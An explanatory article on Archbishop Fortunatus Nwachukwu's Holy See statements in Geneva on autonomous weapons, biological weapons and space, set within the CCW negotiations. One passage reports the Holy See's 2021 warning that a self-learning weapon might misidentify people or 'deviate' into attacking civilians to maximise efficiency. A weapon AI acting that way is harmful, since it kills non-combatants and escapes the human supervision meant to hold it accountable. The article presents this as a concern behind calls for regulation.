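# Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu's Holy See statements in Geneva on autonomous weapons and new technologies

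## Who was Archbishop Nwachukwu in Geneva, and what position did he inherit?

Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu is a Nigerian Catholic churchman who represented the Holy See at the United Nations in Geneva from December 2021 to March 2023. The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church. It conducts diplomacy and joins treaties much as a state does, and its ambassador to the UN in Geneva is called the Permanent Observer. During Nwachukwu's tenure, governments there were arguing over whether to restrict autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Holy See wanted a treaty against them, as it had for years before he arrived, and several of the texts that set out its case come from other people.

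Nwachukwu, born in 1960, trained in theology and in canon law, the Church's own law. He joined the Vatican's diplomatic service on 1 July 1994, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Observer of Holy See Presents Letter of Nomination* (2022). He received his doctorate in canon law in 1996 from the Angelicum, a university in Rome (Angelicum, 2023). From 2002 to 2006 he was a counsellor at the Holy See's mission in Geneva. He then ran protocol at the Secretariat of State in Rome, before serving as ambassador to Nicaragua and, from 2017, to Trinidad and Tobago and twelve other states in and around the Caribbean.

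Pope Francis named Nwachukwu Permanent Observer on 17 December 2021, as ACI Africa reported in *Nigerian-born Apostolic Nuncio appointed Holy See Permanent Observer to UN in Geneva*. The posting ended on 15 March 2023, when the pope made him a secretary of the Dicastery for Evangelization, the Vatican department for missionary work (Holy See Press Office, *Resignations and Appointments*, 2023). He went to the Caribbean in 2017, which some online biographies wrongly give as the start of his Geneva post. The Guardian Nigeria's *Pope Francis names Nigerian priest permanent representative to UN* gave March 2022 as the month he would leave Trinidad, and he presented his letter of nomination in Geneva that month. He therefore worked in Geneva for about a year, and someone else probably read out any Holy See statement from January or February 2022.

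### On whose behalf he spoke

A Holy See ambassador speaks on instruction, like any other ambassador. The Secretariat of State, the Vatican office in charge of foreign relations, accredits each delegation to an international organisation. The delegation represents the Holy See, not Vatican City, the small state that serves as its territory, as the Holy See Mission to the UN explains in *Our History*. According to the mission, other governments seek "orientation and spiritual inspiration" from these contacts, not political support or material aid. The speeches fit that description, drawing on papal texts and earlier Holy See statements, which each ambassador tends to repeat closely.

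The Holy See mission's statements in Geneva drew closely on earlier ones. In November 2018 Nwachukwu's predecessor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, told governments there that they had "an imperative duty to act promptly" to prevent an arms race (Catholic News Agency, *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots*, 2018). In August 2021, after Jurkovič had left, the mission used almost the same sentence, with "urgently" in place of "promptly" (National Catholic Register, *Vatican*, 2021). Nwachukwu's successor, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, also drew on earlier texts in a Holy See statement of August 2024, citing a working paper the mission had submitted in 2021 and an address by Pope Francis to the G7.

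The arguments in Nwachukwu's speeches are therefore good evidence of the Holy See's position but weak evidence of his own views. He may have drafted much of what he read out, but the published statements don't show how much. If he did shape them, he more likely influenced the choice of examples and emphasis than the demands.

### Autonomy, control and the law of war

UN papers call autonomous weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The Red Cross definition, which The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican official* reproduces, covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. By that definition the land mine was the first autonomous weapon, and artificial intelligence matters because it greatly expands what such weapons can do. The definition excludes a drone whose pilot watches a video feed and decides when to fire, but it includes one that a crew sends over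 an area to find and strike whatever matches a stored profile, even though people built, programmed and launched it.

Human control is harder to pin down, and states have no agreed definition. In general terms it means enough human understanding, judgement and power to intervene for a person to be responsible for an attack. The Holy See offered something more exact in a working paper of April 2016. The international lawyer Diego Mauri, in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, draws three conditions from it:

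- someone supervises the machine and can at least call off a particular mission;
- the operator knows every course of action open to the machine;
- the surroundings are "perfectly circumscribed and known".

Few battlefields would meet the last condition of this test. Mauri adds that a nominally supervised system still counts as autonomous if it acts too fast for anyone to react. Later Holy See texts often use "supervision" or "oversight" where other delegations use "control".

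International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all sides whatever their reasons for fighting. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage they expect, and must take precautions to spare civilians. Much of the dispute in Geneva concerns whether a machine can apply these rules. The Holy See also objects that a machine should not decide to kill a person even when the killing would be lawful.

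### The forums

Most of the talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*. The convention's bans and limits are in attached protocols, which cover land mines, blinding lasers and incendiary weapons, among other subjects, according to Catholic Review. States accept each protocol separately. The UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 128 parties to the convention in March 2025, of which 117 had accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons and 99 the one on explosive remnants of war. A protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the governments that chose to join it.

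The detailed work falls to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which the CCW's parties created in December 2016 to replace three earlier meetings of experts. Any party can take part. The group's 2022 mandate, which UNODA reproduces, was to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures "by consensus", with international humanitarian law and "relevant ethical perspectives" as guides. It had ten days for this, five in March and five in July. Under a consensus rule, a single government can hold up a text that all the others accept, and the governments with the most advanced weapons programmes take part.

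The Human Rights Council debates and adopts resolutions on human rights but does not negotiate weapons treaties. It consists of 47 states with three-year terms, which ICNL's *UN Human Rights Council* breaks down by region. Only members vote, and a majority is enough to pass a text. Other states, international organisations and campaign groups attend as observers and play an active part in the sessions, according to the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2018).

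The title "Permanent Observer" describes the Holy See's role at the Council well but its role in the CCW poorly. At the Council, the Holy See can speak but not vote. CNEWA's *The Holy See at the United Nations* dates its permanent observer status at the UN to 1964, and the mission says the Holy See chose that status to stay neutral in political disputes. In the CCW, the Holy See is a full party. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on prohibitions or restrictions on the use of certain conventional weapons* records that it joined on 22 July 1997 and that the treaty has bound it since 22 January 1998. Where decisions require consensus, its objection formally counts for as much as that of the United States or Russia. But it has no weapons programme to trade away, so in practice it depends on persuasion.

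When the Holy See joined the CCW in 1997, it deposited a declaration that called recent changes to the treaty's rules on mines "insufficient and inadequate" and presented its accession as support for a total ban on anti-personnel mines. It has since taken a similar approach to autonomous weapons, using its seat to ask for more than the treaty provides.

### The position before he arrived

Archbishops Silvano Tomasi, Permanent Observer until 2016, and Jurkovič, his successor until June 2021, built the position that Nwachukwu inherited. Tomasi raised the issue of autonomous weapons in November 2013, in a speech largely about armed drones. On 13 May 2014, at the first CCW expert meeting on the subject, he spoke of a "dehumanization of warfare", according to Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014). The mission followed with working papers in 2015 and 2016, openly supporting prohibition in the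 title of the second. In November 2018 Jurkovič asked the CCW's parties to prohibit the weapons outright. Mauri, drawing on a campaigners' count from October 2019, lists the Holy See among 30 states that wanted a ban.

The post was vacant for six months after Jurkovič left. The timing was awkward because the GGE's mandate ran out in 2021 and governments had to decide that December what should follow. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, called the year a critical juncture. The Holy See's mission made three statements to the GGE, on 3, 4 and 5 August 2021, which press reports attribute to the mission without naming a speaker.

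In its statement of 3 August, the Holy See warned about swarms of "'kamikaze' mini-drones". A weapon that teaches itself to recognise targets from a limited set of examples may pick up an unnoticed bias and misidentify people. The mission argued that a swarm makes this worse because its collective behaviour is partly random, which could cause indiscriminate harm in a city. National Catholic Reporter's *'Killer robots' pose threat to innocent civilians* reports that the statement also said a self-learning weapon might "deviate" into attacking non-combatants to maximise efficiency. The statement added that the law of war calls for "interpretation, good faith and prudential judgment", which only people can supply.

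In its statement the next day, the Holy See moved from the behaviour of particular weapons to their effect on states. It warned of an "irreversible alteration of the nature of warfare" that would force every government to reassess its military capabilities, and asked for a "cautious and preventative approach". Better engineering might answer some of the first day's warning, but this second concern would remain even if the weapons worked perfectly. The original warning about kamikaze and swarm drones came four months before Nwachukwu's appointment, though he also spoke about them himself on 6 March 2023.

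The fullest version of the inherited position is a working paper, "Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems". UNODA lists it as CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3, submitted by the Holy See to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference of 13 to 17 December 2021. The phrase "normative and operational framework" comes from the GGE, which was supposed to be working on one. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, in *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, dates the paper to 20 December, three days after Nwachukwu's appointment. That may be the day the UN issued it. The paper is very unlikely to be his work, because the Holy See was already presenting its proposals during the conference.

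Its central demand is a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol rather than a declaration or a list of good practices. The treaty would guarantee "adequate, meaningful and consistent human supervision" of weapons, which the paper then breaks into separate conditions. Until then, the Holy See wants a moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons. A halt to development would affect even research programmes that have not yet produced a weapon. The moratorium also depends on the goodwill of the same governments that were holding up the treaty.

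The remaining proposal is an international organisation for artificial intelligence. It would promote the "fullest possible exchange" of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses and secure every state's right to take part. The language is very close to Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that have given up the bomb. The drafters seem to have had a similar bargain in mind, with states accepting limits on the weapon in return for shared access to the technology.

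Monsignor John Putzer presented these demands at the conference. He was the mission's chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs an embassy while it has no ambassador. According to Zengarini's Vatican News report, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, Putzer expressed disappointment at how little the GGE had achieved and repeated the call for treaty negotiations and for a moratorium in the meantime. He probably spoke on Tuesday 14 December, although Zengarini gives the date as Wednesday the 15th. The speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* includes the Holy See only on the Tuesday, once in the general debate and once in a committee. Vatican News' *Holy See ever rising military expenditure is scandalous* (2021) also dates a speech by Putzer to that day.

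The Holy See kept using Putzer's wording, with one word changed, after he and Nwachukwu had left the debate. According to Word&Way's *Vatican Presses World Leaders at UN to Work on Rules*, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that it was "imperative to ensure adequate, meaningful, and consistent human oversight" of weapons. Gallagher said "oversight" where Putzer had said "supervision", and he also asked for a pause and an AI organisation. The Holy See was still asking for the moratorium in February 2026, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

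The December conference granted none of it. Zengarini writes that most states favoured a legal limit on autonomy in weapons, and blames the slow progress on resistance from countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia. Vatican News' *Geneva* (2021) reported that the meeting closed on 17 December with a renewed mandate for the GGE but no agreement on how to regulate the weapons. Pope Francis appointed Nwachukwu the same day.

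## What did he tell states about autonomous weapons, and what came of it?

Sources clearly attribute only one CCW speech on autonomous weapons to Nwachukwu. He gave it on 6 March 2023, nine days before his transfer, and said that wars were becoming "playgrounds" for testing new weapons. The GGE ended that year's work in May with a non-binding report. By September 2026, governments were considering a draft text but had not agreed on a treaty.

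States discussed autonomous weapons at four CCW meetings during his tenure: GGE sessions in March and July 2022, the annual meeting of the treaty's parties in November 2022, and another GGE session in March 2023.

### The GGE sessions of 2022

The GGE met in March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia's delegation refused to let it work in formal session, arguing that sanctions had made it harder for experts to travel from Moscow and that this was discrimination. Because the group works by consensus, Russia could hold up even the adoption of the agenda.

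Acheson (2022), in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror*, reports that the dispute took up two of the session's five days. Russia then allowed only informal talks, with the webcast off. Ray Acheson, of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a ban, had to rely on second-hand accounts of the last three days, though the opening quarrel was public. Switzerland said it had no travel rule that kept Russian officials out, and Germany said Russia had chosen not to send anyone. The United Kingdom pointed out that Covid restrictions had kept it away from the December 2021 review conference, and that it had not held up that meeting.

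In the time left, delegations discussed three proposals:

- Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States offered a set of principles and "good practices", which governments would apply voluntarily.
- The United Kingdom separately proposed a manual on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. One model was the Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law of cyber operations.
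- Ten governments, among them Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, proposed a roadmap to a new CCW protocol.

Supporters of the good practices called them a reasonable compromise for a group that disagreed so widely. South Korea thought states were still at an early stage of understanding the weapons. New Zealand objected that the paper left out prohibitions and seemed to permit a weapon that selects its targets without a human operator. Palestine, a party to the CCW, objected that voluntary rules would differ from country to country, and that adopting them might give the impression that states had dealt with the problem while they remained free to use the weapons.

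The roadmap's sponsors believed that states already agreed on more than the official record showed. According to the Philippines, a few governments had kept the points of agreement out of the previous year's report. The sponsors wanted the group to record what it agreed on, then recommend negotiations on that basis. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 70 CCW parties in favour of a binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. That was more than half the membership, but under the consensus rule a majority could not decide the matter.

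No text by Nwachukwu is available from the March or July session. In March he was just taking up the post. The Holy See was not among the roadmap's sponsors, although the protocol they wanted was close to what it had asked for three months earlier. It was also not among the 23 governments on whose behalf Switzerland called for "effective and multilaterally agreed rules, limits, and prohibitions" on the final afternoon. As a full party, the Holy See could have joined either group. Nothing suggests that it disagreed with the aim, so its absence probably reflects a habit of speaking for itself.

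The group adopted a report in July, but the report did not open treaty negotiations. When the CCW's parties met that November, they still asked the group to work out "possible measures".

### The annual meeting of November 2022

The Holy See spoke in the general debate on 16 November 2022. The speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2022 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2022) identifies its representative only as "Mr.", which could mean Nwachukwu or any other man on the mission's staff, and no text of the speech is available. The speech may not have dealt with autonomous weapons, because a general debate covers the whole convention. More than thirty states and organisations spoke in the separate discussion of the GGE's report that followed, but the Holy See did not.

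The meeting gave the group ten more days in 2023, five in March and five in May, and told it to "intensify" its consideration of proposals, according to the mandate that UNODA reproduces. The group's task otherwise stayed the same, as did the consensus rule. Reaching Critical Will complained in *Procedural tyranny continues at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2022) that one delegation had again overridden nearly everyone else and that the CCW was "turning into a one-state forum". That delegation was probably Russia's. Acheson had already blamed Russia for blocking a stronger mandate in 2021, and Russian delegates spoke repeatedly in the last exchanges over the November report.

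### The statement of 6 March 2023

Nwachukwu spoke on the opening morning of the next GGE session. The log in the United Nations' *2022 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies in the area* (2023) shows that the Holy See took the floor at 11:48, straight after Palestine, and spoke for about six minutes. The log lists only delegations, but the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales names Nwachukwu as the speaker and quotes two short passages. These are the best evidence of what he said, because no full text is available.

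In the first, he spoke of the "proliferation and a growing use of such technologies" in various conflicts, which he said were becoming "'playgrounds' for the testing of more and more sophisticated weapons". In the second, he cited "the increased and widespread use of armed drones, including kamikaze and swarm drones". A kamikaze drone carries explosives and destroys itself when it hits its target. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their movements.

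The Holy See had been predicting this spread for nearly a decade. In May 2014 Archbishop Tomasi rejected the argument that a state may as well build autonomous weapons because someone else will. He said smaller states and armed groups probably could not develop such complex systems themselves, but could copy them fairly easily once larger states had developed them. Nwachukwu could describe proliferation as already happening. The war in Ukraine was the most obvious example, though neither quoted passage names a country. The war also complicates Tomasi's account, because many of the cheap explosive drones used there are made from ordinary commercial parts, and their makers did not have to wait for a great power to design them.

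The mission's tone had also changed. In August 2021 it had warned that swarms "could lead to high risks for civilians", the National Catholic Register reported, whereas Nwachukwu said "we are witnessing" the spread of these technologies. The bishops' conference quotes him in a passage that also cites a UN panel's March 2021 report on Libya, which described weapons programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. The report is evidence that such weapons had reached a battlefield, but it does not prove that one of them chose and killed a person without human involvement.

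His charge about testing is the more distinctive part of the speech. Palestine had made a similar point a year earlier, warning that the global north would develop autonomous weapons and that armies would test and use them in the global south. In the words quoted, Nwachukwu does not explain why testing in wartime is wrong, but the reasons are easy to infer. People near the fighting suffer from an unfinished weapon's errors without having agreed to the trial, and the developer uses what it learns in the next version.

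The complaint arguably applies to any new weapon, since armies have always learned from their wars. A stronger reason to treat autonomy separately comes from AutoNorms, a research project at the University of Southern Denmark, which told the same GGE session that as these systems multiply, a norm of reduced human control "risks spreading silently". By the time diplomats agree on how much control the law should require, soldiers may already be used to less. If that is right, waiting does harm, which strengthens the Holy See's case for a moratorium during negotiations.

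Nwachukwu's examples only partly fit the GGE's subject, autonomous weapons. A kamikaze drone that a pilot steers all the way to its target is not autonomous. Swarms come closer, because one person can hardly direct dozens of aircraft separately. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would therefore leave out much of the drone warfare he described. The passages could mean that he saw the drones as a sign of where weapons were heading, or that he wanted limits on armed drones as well.

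They also contain no request to governments. The bishops' conference then calls for a treaty and a moratorium, but takes both from the Holy See's 2021 working paper. Nwachukwu very likely asked for a treaty, since Putzer had done so in December 2021 and Archbishop Gallagher urged states in September 2023 to negotiate an agreement. He did not put a new proposal in writing. None of the six working papers UNODA lists for the 2023 sessions is from the Holy See.

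### The arguments he was speaking into

The governments Nwachukwu addressed disagreed about what a ban should cover. France wanted to prohibit weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. *Taking on the War-Builders* (Acheson, 2023) quotes the campaign group Article 36, which called this definition "fantastical and unhelpful". Almost no weapon would fall under the ban, because somebody always builds it and decides to send it out. For example, a kamikaze drone that picks its own target would not be banned if a soldier launched it under orders.

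Russia proposed an equally narrow test. It would accept a prohibition only where clear evidence showed that a weapon could never comply with humanitarian law. Russia argued that because armies already had highly autonomous weapons, it must be possible to use them lawfully in some circumstances. Under this test, a weapon that is lawful in an empty stretch of sea would not be prohibited, even if it would be disastrous in a city.

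Israel denied that humanitarian law requires human control at all. Its delegation said the law sets obligations and leaves states to decide how to meet them. Mexico and Chile answered that, by this reasoning, the CCW and every other weapons treaty would be unnecessary. Palestine replied more specifically that nearly every delegation agreed autonomous weapons should be predictable and people should be able to trace how they reached a result, yet existing law contains no such rules because its drafters did not have to consider autonomous machines. This seems the better argument, because a general duty to spare civilians does not specify how long a weapon may search for targets, or over how large an area.

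The United States and Japan made the most serious case against a broad ban. They expected autonomy to improve compliance with the law, and Japan said that processing data faster would help armies tell civilians from fighters and aim more accurately. Venezuela objected that humanitarian law exists to limit suffering and that unregulated weapons lead to violations. Neither this objection nor Nwachukwu's quoted remarks answer Japan's claim, which is about how often machines make mistakes compared with people. His remarks show that the weapons were spreading but include nothing about their accuracy.

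Some governments wanted to postpone the choice. Canada backed the voluntary guidelines and said a treaty could follow once states had agreed on definitions. Acheson objected that certain states were dragging out the work on definitions to prevent a treaty. Palestine asked delegates what rules they would want if they did not know which country they represented, whether it was large or small, or whether it was at war or at peace. The United States replied that states should "trust the process". All ten sponsors of the 2022 roadmap joined four other governments in a new paper for the 2023 sessions. Poland joined the six countries behind the voluntary approach, and neither group had conceded when Nwachukwu left Geneva.

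### From the May 2023 report to the draft of 2026

The GGE finished its work for the year between 15 and 19 May 2023, two months after his transfer. The group concluded in its report that states must meet their obligations under international law throughout the life of a weapon, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). Those obligations already existed, but the International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomous weapons* (2023), described the report as a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations that could form the basis of new rules. The Red Cross wanted more specific and practical regulations and urged states to start negotiating them.

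The Holy See got neither the treaty nor the moratorium it wanted. Supporters of a treaty could build on the division into prohibitions and limits, and opponents had kept everything voluntary.

A second route opened on 1 November 2023, when the General Assembly's committee on disarmament adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons. The Assembly decides by vote, so a single state cannot block it. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the states that welcomed the resolution at the CCW's annual meeting later that month, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*. The United States, India and Türkiye were among those that spoke in favour of dealing with the weapons in the CCW. South Korea, a sponsor of the good practices in 2022, now supported banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the others.

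Moving the talks to the General Assembly would improve the chance of a treaty, but the Holy See would lose its formal equality with the great powers because, unlike member states, it has no vote there. It could still join the resulting treaty, as it did with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states negotiated through the Assembly.

In Geneva, Archbishop Balestrero kept to Nwachukwu's themes. *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) reports that he raised the spread of armed drones at the GGE in March 2024. That August he repeated the charge about wartime testing, but replaced "playgrounds" with "testing grounds", in a speech that appears in Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024). The new phrase is plainer and no longer implies that someone was enjoying the tests. The repetition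 suggests that the charge had become a regular part of the mission's argument.

By then the GGE had a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised as delegations commented. In *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero, Permanent Observer to the United Nations*, Balestrero (2024) called it a "valuable foundation" for a shared understanding. This was a practical step for a delegation that wanted an outright ban, because it meant working on a compromise that other governments might accept.

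The Holy See's diplomats in New York soon added a deadline to the demand. On 22 May 2025 they strongly supported a legally binding instrument "prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) by 2026" (Holy See, 2025), the deadline that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed in July 2023. They also asked for "meaningful human control" over decisions about life and death, instead of "supervision", the Holy See's more usual term.

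The chair's draft was still under discussion when the GGE met in September 2026, two months before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch spoke there on 1 September and praised the draft for combining prohibitions with regulations and for emphasizing the role of humans in the use of force, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The treaty's supporters were already asking for that combination in March 2022, when Russia would not let the group adopt its agenda.

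## What did he say about new technologies at the Human Rights Council and in other UN talks?

Nwachukwu's only documented remark on technology at the Human Rights Council is a sentence about weapons, from a speech on 3 March 2023. No statement by him there on digital technology or artificial intelligence is available. He also addressed a UN conference on biological weapons in November 2022 and a UN working group on threats to satellites and other space systems in February 2023. Only the Council speech is available in full. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales quotes one clause of the biological weapons speech and only summarises the space speech.

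### The Human Rights Council

Nwachukwu's posting overlapped with four Council sessions, and digital technology came up in at least three of them. On 10 March 2022 the Council discussed a report by its Special Rapporteur on privacy, an independent expert. The internet-rights network APC, in *49th session of the Human Rights Council* (2022), welcomed the report's view that data protection should take a "human-centred approach". That September the Council returned to privacy in the digital age, and the Nordic-Baltic countries, in *Item 3* (2022), asked for safeguards on how governments and companies use digital technology. According to IRLA's *2022 in review*, the Council also took up neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity) that year. The Geneva Centre's *Annual full-day meeting on the Rights of the Child* (2023) summarises the Council's meeting of 10 March 2023 on children's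 rights in the digital environment.

No text by Nwachukwu is available from any of these debates, or from a Council debate on new military technologies. The Holy See may still have spoken, since short statements in such debates often go unreported. Privacy and child protection would have suited him as subjects, because a human-centred rule for technology is close to what the Holy See usually asks for.

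The press also reported his Council speeches on subjects other than technology. In June 2022 he condemned pushbacks, in which border forces turn migrants away without considering their claims, and said these often ignore "even a basic consideration of the human person" (Zengarini, *Holy See*, 2022). At the autumn session he said that racial discrimination harms its victims' dignity (Mayaki, 2022). He also warned against "ideological colonization", the imposition of ready-made cultural models on Indigenous peoples (Davao Catholic Herald, *Holy See encourages respect, protection of rights of Indigenous Peoples*). These speeches show how he argued from dignity, but they are not really statements about technology.

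The remark of 3 March 2023 came in the 52nd session's general segment, which is for broad policy statements. In *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu* (2023), he blamed "lethal consequences" on the continued production and use of "new and increasingly sophisticated armaments", and asked governments to pursue "integral disarmament". He said nations find security in mutual trust and cooperation, not in having weapons. He was especially worried about renewed nuclear threats, and he repeated Pope Francis's call for disarmament efforts to cover chemical and conventional weapons too. He did not name a particular technology or propose a treaty.

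He conceded that talk of disarmament might seem "paradoxical" during a war, but said that innocent people die when governments avoid the subject. A government that expects an invasion could reply that disarming first would lead to more deaths, and he does not answer this objection in the speech. The objection is weaker for weapons that armies do not yet rely on, because an agreement not to build them leaves existing defences in place.

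Elsewhere in the speech he called the unequal distribution of Covid vaccines a "glaring example of the law of the strongest prevailing over solidarity". He objected to who received the vaccines, not to the vaccines themselves, and this is probably the closest he came at the Council to judging a technology by whom it serves. He also criticised a "misinterpreted concept of progress", but this referred to donors who attach conditions to aid, particularly on abortion.

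Three days later he used almost the same phrase when he complained to the GGE about "more and more sophisticated weapons", this time giving drones as his example.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction worldwide, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022). Governments signed it in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. Its parties hold a review conference every five years, partly to take account of new science. Covid delayed the ninth conference, which met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022.

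Governments there were arguing about how to enforce the ban and how to share the benefits of biology. The convention has no inspectors, and talks on a protocol to verify compliance had collapsed in 2001. Cuba proposed restarting them, but agreement looked unlikely as the conference opened, according to Global Issues' *‘Critical opportunity’ to protect against biological warfare, countries hear* (2022). UNODA's list of working papers (2022) also includes plans from Switzerland and Russia for scientific advice to the convention, and guidelines from China and Pakistan for scientists' codes of conduct. Iran wanted developing countries to have more access to advances in biology.

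Russia had made enforcement a more pressing problem. In June 2022 it called a formal meeting over laboratories in Ukraine, only the second such meeting in the convention's history, and in October it took its accusations against Ukraine and the United States to the Security Council, according to the UNODA yearbook. The convention had procedures for governments to air the dispute but no inspectors of its own to examine the laboratories.

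*The second day* (2022), from the BioWeapons Prevention Project, reports that the Holy See spoke in the general debate on 29 November. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales identifies Nwachukwu as the speaker and quotes him as saying that the Holy See wants the convention to guarantee that biology "remains solely dedicated to the improvement of health and development".

This principle fits the convention well, because the convention already separates lawful from unlawful work by its purpose. It prohibits biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A list of forbidden organisms would not work, since a laboratory may need a dangerous bacterium to develop a vaccine against it. However, the word "solely" could rule out some work that the convention allows. The convention also permits work for "protective" purposes, which governments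 take to include military research into defences against germ weapons. Nwachukwu may have counted that research as an improvement to health, but the quoted clause doesn't make this clear.

Outsiders also have trouble judging the purpose of research, because vaccine research and weapons research can use much of the same equipment, and the difference may lie in plans that an inspector never sees. In the quoted passage, he does not propose a way to check what laboratories do. He may have proposed one elsewhere in the speech, but he did not submit it as a working paper, since none of the 65 that UNODA lists for the conference are from the Holy See.

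The reference to "development" touched on a dispute over Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, in which member states promise the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology. Poorer countries have long wanted richer ones to do more to honour that promise. The Holy See also used the phrase "fullest possible exchange" in 2021 when it proposed an international organisation for artificial intelligence, so the convention may have been a model for that plan alongside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

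The conference did reach an agreement. In *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*, Dujarric (2022) welcomed its final document as a "glimmer of hope" and praised governments for strengthening the programme of work between review conferences. A working group on reinforcing the convention was still meeting in August 2026, in its ninth session, according to UN Web TV's *7th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group* (2026).

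CBW Events, which follows the talks, warned that if that session failed, many governments would not want to commit another four years to the process at the 2027 review conference. Some delegates had begun to wonder whether another forum would work better. One candidate was the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Moving the work there might help with investigations of alleged attacks, but the Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, which covers the sharing of science for health and development. That sharing was half of what Nwachukwu had asked the convention to protect.

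### Outer space

Nwachukwu spoke to the UN working group on space threats on 3 February 2023, the last day of its third session. The General Assembly had asked the group to recommend "norms, rules and principles of responsible behaviour" to reduce threats by states to space systems (Project Ploughshares, *The Open-Ended Working Group on Space Threats*, 2025). A few governments kept questioning that mandate. The group spent its first two sessions on existing law and on current and future threats, and turned to possible recommendations at the third (Project Ploughshares, *Recommendations by states from the Third Session of the UN OEWG*).

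The emphasis on behaviour reflects a long dispute over what to regulate in space. A satellite that can dock with another to repair it could also damage it, so a rule about what states do in orbit may be more practical than a ban on particular objects. France later argued for this approach, telling the General Assembly's disarmament committee that space threats were "now largely hostile or irresponsible behaviours", according to a United Nations record. Russia and China had instead proposed a treaty in 2008 against placing weapons in space. The United States objected that nobody could verify compliance and that the treaty left out anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground.

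The bishops' conference reports that the Holy See encouraged governments to build on agreements such as the Outer Space Treaty to "ban verifiably" both the stationing of weapons in space and work on new anti-satellite weapons. The aim was to keep space peaceful and help prevent an arms race. The conference cites Nwachukwu's speech but summarizes it in its own words, so he may not have said "verifiably". It does not explain how the ban would be verified.

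If the summary is accurate, he asked for considerably more than the group was set up to provide. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional weapons. A ban on placing any weapon in space, which Russia and China wanted, would cover those too. He also asked for limits on anti-satellite weapons and for verification, both of which the United States had found missing from the Russian and Chinese draft. His request was therefore broader than either side's usual position and probably harder for either to accept.

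A ban on development would be the hardest part to enforce. Missile interceptors can sometimes hit satellites too, so a government could develop an anti-satellite weapon and call it missile defence. The Holy See's New York mission had backed a narrower measure in autumn 2022, when its *Thematic Discussion on Outer Space (Disarmament Aspects)* welcomed a proposed moratorium on anti-satellite tests. Earlier tests had left debris that endangered other objects in orbit. Other countries can observe such a test, but they may not be able to see early research. The wider ban would still have an advantage if governments could enforce it, because a country that has stopped testing may already have a usable weapon.

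The working group finished in September 2023 without agreeing on a report.

### The common-good test

In Catholic teaching, the common good means the conditions that allow everyone in a society to flourish, as individuals and together. The Holy See judges an invention by whether it serves people in this way, not only by whether it is useful or efficient. The 2021 working paper on autonomous weapons asks that technology work towards "furthering the common good of humanity".

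The main source for this approach is *Laudato Si'*, the encyclical, or formal teaching letter, that Pope Francis published in 2015. It is chiefly about the environment, but Francis also says that science and technology are not neutral and asks people to direct them towards progress that is "healthier, more human, more social, more integral". He also argues that technology has grown faster than human responsibility, values and conscience, and the Holy See's New York mission quotes that passage in its *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024). The underlying idea goes back at least to 1982, when Pope John Paul II told the UN that research and technology "must always be at the service of man".

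The bishops' conference connects the encyclical with the Holy See's work on weapons. Nwachukwu's words give less direct evidence of that connection. The footnotes to his Council speech cite other texts by Francis, though he calls the earth "our 'common home'", the phrase in the encyclical's subtitle. The test appears most clearly in the clause on biology, where he names the purposes the science should serve. For space and autonomous weapons, the link is an inference from the Holy See's general position.

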